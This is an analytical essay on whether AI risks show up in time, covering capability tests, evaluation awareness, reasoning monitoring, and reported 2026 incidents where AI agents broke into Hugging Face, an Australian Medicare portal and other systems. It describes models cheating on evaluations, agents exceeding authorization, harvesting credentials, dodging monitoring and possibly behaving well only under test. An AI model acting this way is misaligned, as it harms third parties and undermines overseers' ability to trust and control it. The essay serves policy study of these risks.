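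The argument that there will be only one attempt may also depend on too abrupt a change. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book implicitly assumes a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and other AI. Collier, a reviewer quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, reasons that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal." A commenter on *The Problem*, which presents the case for extreme risk, estimates that three years of work with nearly human-level AI would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

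That would be a very large improvement and would justify policies that keep progress gradual, but it wouldn't remove the problem completely. A smooth increase in power can still end with a system that has a 95% chance of defeating humanity, and nobody can practice on that system first. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so the early failures may look too minor to alarm anyone.

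*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes disasters that society can recover from, even worldwide ones, from permanent loss. People live in many places and circumstances, and some could adapt after severe disruption. An argument that AI would cause human extinction therefore has to explain why attempts to intervene, adapt and recover would all fail, and evidence for one part of the argument doesn't establish the rest. If a terrible AI disaster left most people alive, they could still learn from it. However, the paper also considers the possibility that people could hand over so many decisions to AI that they permanently lose control of their future, without any single disaster to alert them.

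### Precaution without a limit

A more basic objection is that the argument would justify banning almost anything. If a clean record can't count against a hidden danger, a critic could claim that a new vaccine or telephone network will eventually kill everyone. The same reasoning also applies to a ban on AI, which might leave humanity defenseless against some other hidden threat that AI would have detected, so even maximin couldn't settle the choice. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from AGI aren't meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them.

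The objection works against anyone who thinks that being able to imagine a silent catastrophe is enough to justify a ban. It is weaker if there are independent reasons to expect the danger. People feared a silent hazard of this kind before the Large Hadron Collider began operating in 2008. Some thought it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists refuted this with evidence that didn't come from running the collider. Cosmic rays had caused collisions at least as energetic for billions of years, and the Earth and far denser stars had survived.

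Nobody has comparable evidence that superintelligent AI would be safe, since it has never existed in nature. There is also a plausible mechanism by which it could cause a catastrophe, and many people in the field take the risk seriously. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers who work on language-processing AI thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. These reasons distinguish AI from an arbitrary imagined danger, but they don't establish how probable a catastrophe is.

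A permanent ban would also be an irreversible bet. It could deprive the world of medicines and wealth, and enforcing it might require an authority that was itself dangerous. The harm from a mistaken ban would also mostly go unnoticed, because nobody can identify the patients an unbuilt AI would have saved. Bostrom, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, counts the permanent destruction of humanity's "potential for desirable future development" as an existential risk alongside extinction. If much of that potential depends on AI, a permanent ban could be an existential catastrophe by his definition.

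### Policies that don't wait for harm

People who expect the lesson to come too late generally want developers to prove that a system is safe before they build it or make it more powerful. This is stricter than staged approval based on good behavior, which a strategic system would pass. The proof would have to include something the system couldn't fake, such as a reliable account of how it reaches its decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can currently explain in detail what goes wrong inside a misbehaving AI. If they are right, requiring proof today would in effect stop development of the most advanced systems.

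They would rather stop it openly, through an international agreement. Their book proposes international monitoring of advanced AI chips and suggests that the threshold might be as low as eight of the best chips from 2024. They also want governments to plan now, so that officials are ready when a smaller disaster makes the public willing to act. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues for starting early. If AI dramatically speeds up technological progress, there will be no time for slow trial and error, and some measures, such as agreements to share power, will be possible only if people begin before the acceleration.

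These policies still allow learning from research that doesn't require building the dangerous system. A government can loosen a requirement for proof as methods improve, and the parties to a halt can agree to end it. In the permit example, where each year of delay reduces the value by a tenth, a halt of less than about 17 years that ended with a perfect test would be better than permitting the system now. A longer halt that ended this way would still be better than a permanent ban, which would be worth nothing.

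Ending a halt would be much easier than restoring it after someone had built a superintelligence, but ending it suddenly could also be dangerous. If chips and algorithms had kept improving during the halt, developers might skip several generations of models at once and miss warning signs that could have appeared in weaker models. The halt agreement could reduce that danger by specifying what evidence would allow development to resume, and by letting developers increase the power of their systems only one step at a time.

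## Whether tests and monitoring show danger in time

Triggers, staged releases and halts that end once agreed evidence is available work only if someone can detect the danger before it causes irreversible harm. Testers can now measure many of the skills that would make an AI system dangerous, at least until models become too capable for the tests. They are much less able to find out what a system would do if it detected no monitoring.

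### Tests that models outgrow

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of AI progress, the 50% time horizon. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled programmers and security specialists to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each task to a model six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%.

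A model with a two-hour horizon still fails many tasks that a person can do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The test tasks are also tidier than most real work, because a computer has to be able to score them.

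Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or longer, and METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks it fails as well as tasks it solves, so a model that solves nearly all of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. The estimates of how long people take are also least certain for long tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the others.

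OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added another difficulty in June 2026, because METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different results, depending on how it counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
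|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied, that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. That conclusion was probably right, but if a law had set a trigger at a 24-hour horizon, nobody could have said whether Sol had reached it.

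In November 2026, METR published results from a longer set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would reach a working month in less than eight months. Testers who want to time people on month-long tasks will have to start well before models can do them.

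The update also included tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. So testers can't yet rely on AI to design the evaluations they need to keep up with its progress.

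There is also some doubt about what the trend measures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models and found that a task's difficulty for AI barely increases as the time it takes humans rises from 2 minutes to 30, but increases steadily after that. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time estimated partly from the years when models' horizons were under 30 minutes may be a poor guide to later years.

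### Cyberattack skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, applies a similar method to cyberattacks. It gives models tasks that require finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems, and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. When AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May, it couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun.

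The November estimate of an eight-month doubling time implies growth by a factor of 2.8 in a year, while the February estimate of 4.7 months implies a factor of 5.9. A government that planned its defenses around the November estimate would have prepared for about half the growth implied by the February one.

AISI has nearly run out of hard tasks too. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the published horizons therefore understate what an attacker who uses more tokens could achieve.

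AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the harder of its two simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI had already tested an earlier version of the same model, so a rule requiring only one test per model would have missed the improvement. But the simulated networks had no active defenses, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would do against a well-protected bank.

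Governments nevertheless had a useful warning. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published before either of those models, showed that AI could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI's May update came out almost four months before OpenAI released Astra, the first model it classified as Critical for cyberattacks. The estimates of speed were too low, but readers could tell from them that AI's cyber skills were growing within months.

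### Test scores and real work

Test scores can exaggerate what models do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with data from inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores are more than 30 times as long.

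His comparison is a good reason to doubt that AI is about to replace researchers. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can easily check whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't. Performance in real use is also improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

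Companies never release some of the most important evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about that estimate. It was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

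Outsiders can't settle that disagreement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it could have helped competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. A regulator that saw only released models would therefore have learned of it late.

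### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Measuring what people can do with a model's help is harder still. AISI finds that models now far surpass people with PhDs on biology questions, but cautions that knowledge alone doesn't make a model as helpful in a laboratory as a trained researcher. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* went further, announcing that AI was helping non-experts succeed at lab work they couldn't do before.

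Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested how AI models affect novices' performance on biology tasks. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus. They randomly chose about half of them to use the leading AI models, with the safety filters switched off, as well as the internet. The others had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

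Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or making success 2.6 times as likely. A regulator shouldn't treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that the models were safe.

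The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than expected. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Hong and colleagues had about a quarter as many.

Measures of partial progress were more informative, with people with AI ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in an analysis designed after the results were in. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Partial progress could serve as an early warning, since people are likely to get further through a procedure before many of them finish it. But the benefit in 2025 was probably modest, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

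The trial ended on August 22, 2025, and the paper is dated February 18, 2026. For most of the trial, the newest models available included Claude Opus 4 and o3; GPT-5 arrived with two weeks left. By the time the results came out, companies had replaced all of these with better models. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, as METR's software tests suggest, it roughly quadrupled between the start of the trial and the paper's publication. Nobody knows how much of that improvement would carry over to laboratory work, and someone would have to run another trial to find out.

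A careful trial of this kind is unlikely to be quick. Hong and colleagues conclude that biosecurity policy must adapt to continuous testing instead of relying on a fixed judgment about current models. A permanent trial that enrolled a new group every few months would shorten the delay, but it would be expensive. Until such a trial exists, regulators have to choose between fast tests that may not reflect real use and realistic trials of models that people no longer use.

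### How accurate forecasts have been

If evidence arrives late, regulators can act on forecasts of what it will show, but many recent forecasts of AI progress have been too low. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March 5, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she considered this forecast much too conservative because METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That measurement was very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

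Astra's reported figure in November was a working week, or about 40 hours. METR was using a different set of tasks by then, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Cotra's range was more useful than her central estimate. In a similar case described by thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

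Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the biology trial. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without it. Both predictions were too high, and the trial didn't find the large benefit they expected. People seem to underestimate how fast models improve on tests but overestimate how much those models help beginners, so regulators can't correct every forecast by assuming that things will happen sooner.

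These mistakes are at least easy to find. Cotra had stated a number and a date, so she could see within two months that the number was too low. A regulator could update its forecasts just as often and base its triggers on the high end of the range.

In November 2025, METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk partly by extrapolating progress six months ahead, though it couldn't rule out a break in the trend. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes. Three months later, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a time horizon more than four times as long. If time horizons had doubled every four months, the increase would have been only 1.7-fold. A regulator that extrapolates needs a margin wide enough for jumps of that size, including jumps by a different company.

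### Models that recognize a test

Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than a demonstrated skill, because a model can behave well just for the test but can't demonstrate a skill it doesn't have. How much this matters depends on how well the model can recognize that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

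Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognize a test, and never when it does. If it recognizes 2% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 9.8%. If it recognizes 20.6%, they will measure 7.9%, which is still alarming. If it recognizes 99%, they will measure 0.1%, and 100 tests will probably find no misbehavior. On these assumptions, the level of awareness in the 2025 experiment would have lowered the measured rate without hiding the problem. The increase in awareness is more worrying, and METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol the following June.

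Developers also monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

A year later, OpenAI's safety overview for Astra reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Such monitoring depends on how well a model's written reasoning matches what it does, and there is less to read when a model can do more without writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a LessWrong post, estimates that without written reasoning Astra can do tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. AISI's estimate, for mathematics only, is about 30 minutes. The team that wrote the post had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by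 the end of the decade.

Good behavior can also become harder to interpret as models improve. METR found it partly reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, since a company that catches and reports such faults would probably catch worse ones. A future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, METR added, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think ordinary testing before release can show whether such a model has fewer faults or is hiding them, and says evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out. In the Sol evaluation, OpenAI had to approve what METR published. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

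### Dangers that grow by degrees

Tests give the best warning of skills that improve gradually. A model that completes a third of a simulated attack scores higher than one that can't begin, and a test can record that a beginner got halfway through a laboratory procedure. Regulators can measure such skills repeatedly and set a trigger well below the dangerous level. The estimates will often be wrong by a factor of two or more, but a wide safety margin can allow for that.

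Tests may not reveal a model's dangerous intentions, since a treacherous model that recognizes a test will pass it. Even if the model hides nothing, tests can miss behavior that occurs only when it has the opportunity, such as the swarm's attack on Hugging Face.

For now, evaluators largely avoid having to judge models' intentions by relying on the limits of what the models can do. METR focused its evaluation of Sol on capabilities because it considered them the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models, and it expects alignment to matter more as capabilities improve. That argument for safety fails once a model has the skills to cause a catastrophe. Regulators can therefore use capability tests to estimate roughly when they will need to have much better evidence about intentions or decide not to go further without it.

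## Whether incidents lead to action

Testers have trouble judging a model's intentions partly because they have to invent the opportunities for harm. In 2026, models from several companies came across real opportunities and broke into computer systems without authorization. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents are a fair test of how people respond to a warning sign. A warning sign is an observation, made before a catastrophe, that should raise the estimate of the catastrophe's probability enough to change a decision. Soares had predicted in 2022 that governments wouldn't respond properly even to a clear one.

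### The incidents

| Incident | Date | When the developer knew | When it told outsiders | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models break into three organizations | From April | By July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic paused some testing and training for several weeks |
| Google's incident | May | By September | September | Google signed a voluntary accord at the White House |
| OpenAI agent enters a Medicare portal in Australia | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | OpenAI began reporting faster, and Australia planned a law |
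| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, with signs from May | July 21 | OpenAI paused some training and tightened its security |

The attack on Hugging Face was the last of these incidents to happen, but it became public first because the victim noticed it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, and two days later the company announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI then searched the records of billions of past runs and found the Medicare breach from June. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during tests. So an incident that an outsider could see led to the discovery or disclosure of others, some months old.

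In the Medicare case, most of the delay came before OpenAI contacted the agency that runs Medicare. The agent was assigned to research medical spending and hacked into a government statistics portal to get non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents that the Australian government released to parliament. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened. They emailed the agency 29 days later, on September 10. The agency checked that inbox once a day, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

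OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government. (The count is 84 days from June 18, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It was still June 18 in California.) A law requiring companies to report incidents within two days of discovery would have shortened the delay by about four weeks. To eliminate the other 54 days, someone would have had to catch the agent at the time.

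OpenAI also missed an easy chance to raise the breach. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on September 1, and it didn't come up, according to a Guardian Australia story retold in Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told parliament that employees had treated the breach as a technical problem and wanted to discuss it with technical staff on the other side. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

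### What the companies did

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked away the research model mainly responsible and restricted its agents' internet access. In August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some training of models meant for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. On September 20, a configuration error gave another research model limited internet access. California's later complaint against the company, described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened.

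OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models until October 1. By the company's count, the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic, which in February had dropped its pledge to pause, halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

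OpenAI's two pauses add up to about 25 days, and neither covered all of the company's work. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, 25 days is about a fifth of the doubling time. But during the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that the company then fixed.

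The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review earlier that year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every such flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this claim.

OpenAI's conduct changed most in how quickly it told victims. In September it published a new policy on disclosing incidents, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. Kwon told the parliamentary hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and notifies those affected before it fully understands what happened. He gave the example of another break-in, in New South Wales the week before, which the company had reported within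 48 hours, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*. That is a great improvement on the earlier delay of 83 days.

OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise to embed outside evaluators. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why the terms of access matter. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That excluded the signs that staff had seen in May and June. METR has since listed what an independent inquiry needs, including the ability to rerun the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. American air-crash investigators have comparable powers by law, whereas METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's consent.

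### What governments did

On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on advanced AI. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The first deadlines came out of a meeting on December 3. Each company is to hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

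Two weeks before the accord, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media had asked the Senate for stronger measures. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short unless the government also set binding standards. On the day the accord was signed, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

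| Response | Status in early December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses and the shelved release | The company decides when to resume or release | No |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Promised, with partial access so far | No |
| White House accord | First deadline December 31 | No |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Under way | Not unless it leads to an order |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Filed November 16 | If the state wins |
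| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | If it passes |
| Australian AI law | Bill planned for 2027 | If it passes |

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers the whole industry. An official confirmed the inquiry on September 30, but it had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it's poor evidence that the attack led the government to act.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is clearly a response to the cyberattacks, and the first by a state, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. It asks a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. The state alleges that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but had made only 27 public. No court has tested these claims. The state also wants penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants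 for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and to systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack that prompted the bill began inside a test and was mostly carried out by a model that OpenAI had never released, so the bill would not cover much of it.

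Australia has gone further towards a binding rule. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government ordered a rapid review after the Medicare breach and accepted every recommendation. Developers would have to report misaligned behavior and cyber incidents immediately. A new regulator would evaluate models independently and could impose penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

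Soares's prediction looks about half right so far. Companies changed their conduct within weeks, and state and foreign governments have begun to use or seek legal powers, but the American federal government, which has the most influence over these companies, has only asked them for promises.

### Misconfigured tests or early forms of the failure

People also disagree about whether the incidents should have changed much. On the milder interpretation, the tests were badly set up. OpenAI had asked models with reduced safeguards to exploit software flaws, and they found some that nobody meant them to find. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped reconstruct the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." Anthropic's incidents also happened in misconfigured tests. If configuration is the whole problem, better-sealed test environments would solve it.

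OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) offers some support for this interpretation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack came from those 198. The agents were stuck on problems that may have had no solution, and they rarely gave up.

The same account also supports a more worrying interpretation. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but kept considering it. Others stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Most already had the answers they had been sent to find, but kept attacking because they mistakenly thought the grader would also check how they had found them. OpenAI traced some of this behavior to training. During one run, agents probed the systems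 around them more and more often, and were sometimes rewarded for it. If a model had learned such habits, a better-sealed environment would contain it but wouldn't remove the habits.

One of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI also uses the term "warning shot." California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the company, describing the attack in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) as "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI replied to the lawsuit that every major AI lab has run into the same problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). That claim may help OpenAI in court, but it is also a reason to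 have rules for every major lab.

The Medicare breach is harder to blame on a bad test, because nobody had asked that agent to hack anything. How much it should change someone's mind depends on how surprising the breach would be if models had no general tendency to break rules to finish a task. Suppose a regulator puts the chance of such a tendency at 20%. If a breach like this is four times as likely when the tendency exists as when it doesn't, the estimate should rise to 50%. For an attack during a hacking test, the ratio might be only 1.2, which would raise the estimate to 23%. These ratios are guesses, and two reasonable people who chose different ones could draw very different conclusions from the same incident.

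The agents in these incidents wrote out their plans where monitors could read them and were mostly trying to do well on assigned tasks, so none of the incidents resembles a treacherous turn. The incidents are good evidence that capable agents will exceed their authority when it helps them finish a job, but much weaker evidence about whether a future system would hide a goal of its own.

### Thalidomide

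Disasters have sometimes produced lasting rules. The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. By the usual estimate, the drug caused about 10,000 children to be born with missing or shortened limbs and other injuries. Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961.

Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States. A 1938 law, passed after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received the thalidomide application in September 1960 and kept sending it back because she found the evidence too weak. The applicant had meanwhile given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for what it called trials, and 17 American children were born with injuries.

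Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, but by the summer of 1962 a Senate committee had cut much of his reform bill. On July 15, *The Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept thalidomide off the American market. President Kennedy signed a strong new drug law 87 days later. It required companies to prove that drugs worked, ended automatic approval when the FDA failed to act on an application, and made researchers obtain patients' consent in most trials. These rules still underlie American drug licensing.

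The requirement to prove that a drug is effective would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. That requirement came from proposals Kefauver had already made. The disaster gave Congress a reason to act at once, but reformers had spent years preparing much of the law that Congress passed.

### Challenger

Repeated warnings can also make people less alarmed. In November 1981, after the second flight of the space shuttle, engineers found that hot gas had damaged one of the rubber seals in a booster rocket. The design allowed for no such damage. NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, studied the damage, decided that the seal had enough safety margin and kept flying. Seals were damaged again on later flights, and the shuttle came back each time.

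The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), calls this the normalization of deviance. Engineers and managers didn't knowingly break the rules. Each time they accepted some damage, it became part of what they considered normal, and they made the next decision on that basis.

On the evening of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger the next morning because cold might stiffen the seals. They wanted a temperature of at least 53°F, the lowest at any earlier launch, but the forecast was below freezing. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

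The flight records contained a much clearer warning than the engineers presented that evening. They discussed flights with seal damage, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The link with temperature is obvious when the undamaged flights are included. In the 23 earlier flights with usable records, the main booster seals were damaged on all four flights below 65°F and on only three of the 19 warmer ones.

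OpenAI staff also saw warning signs and continued their evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an improvised message board in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board on June 27, two weeks before the attack, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. The security team repaired it, and the evaluations resumed.

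The comparison with Challenger has limits. NASA had more than four years of warnings and had discussed them at length. OpenAI had less than two months, and the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what another team had seen in May, so OpenAI's failure was at least as much one of communication as of habit.

OpenAI's agents have already affected more than 100 organizations without causing a disaster. If the next hundred cases also do little damage, staff could start to treat break-ins as routine, and that habit may now become the larger danger. Even a disaster may not break the habit for long. After Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the failed joint. But foam from the fuel tank kept breaking off and hitting the shuttle, and managers came to see it as a maintenance problem. In 2003, foam damage destroyed Columbia and killed another seven astronauts.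 A preset trigger offers some protection against this habit. If any unauthorized internet access automatically stopped a training run, nobody on call would have to decide whether the access was serious enough to stop it.

### When a warning leads to law

In political science, a focusing event is one that suddenly draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), adds that it must be rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and become known to officials and the public at about the same time. He found that some focusing events affect policy more than others. After an earthquake, an established community of scientists and engineers was ready to press Congress for measures to reduce future damage. There was no comparable community in Washington for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief.

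John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a law usually passes when a recognized problem, a prepared solution and favorable politics coincide, and that a disaster seldom supplies all three. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, Congress passed an oil-spill law the following year. It acted quickly because proposals for such a law had been stuck in Congress for over a decade.

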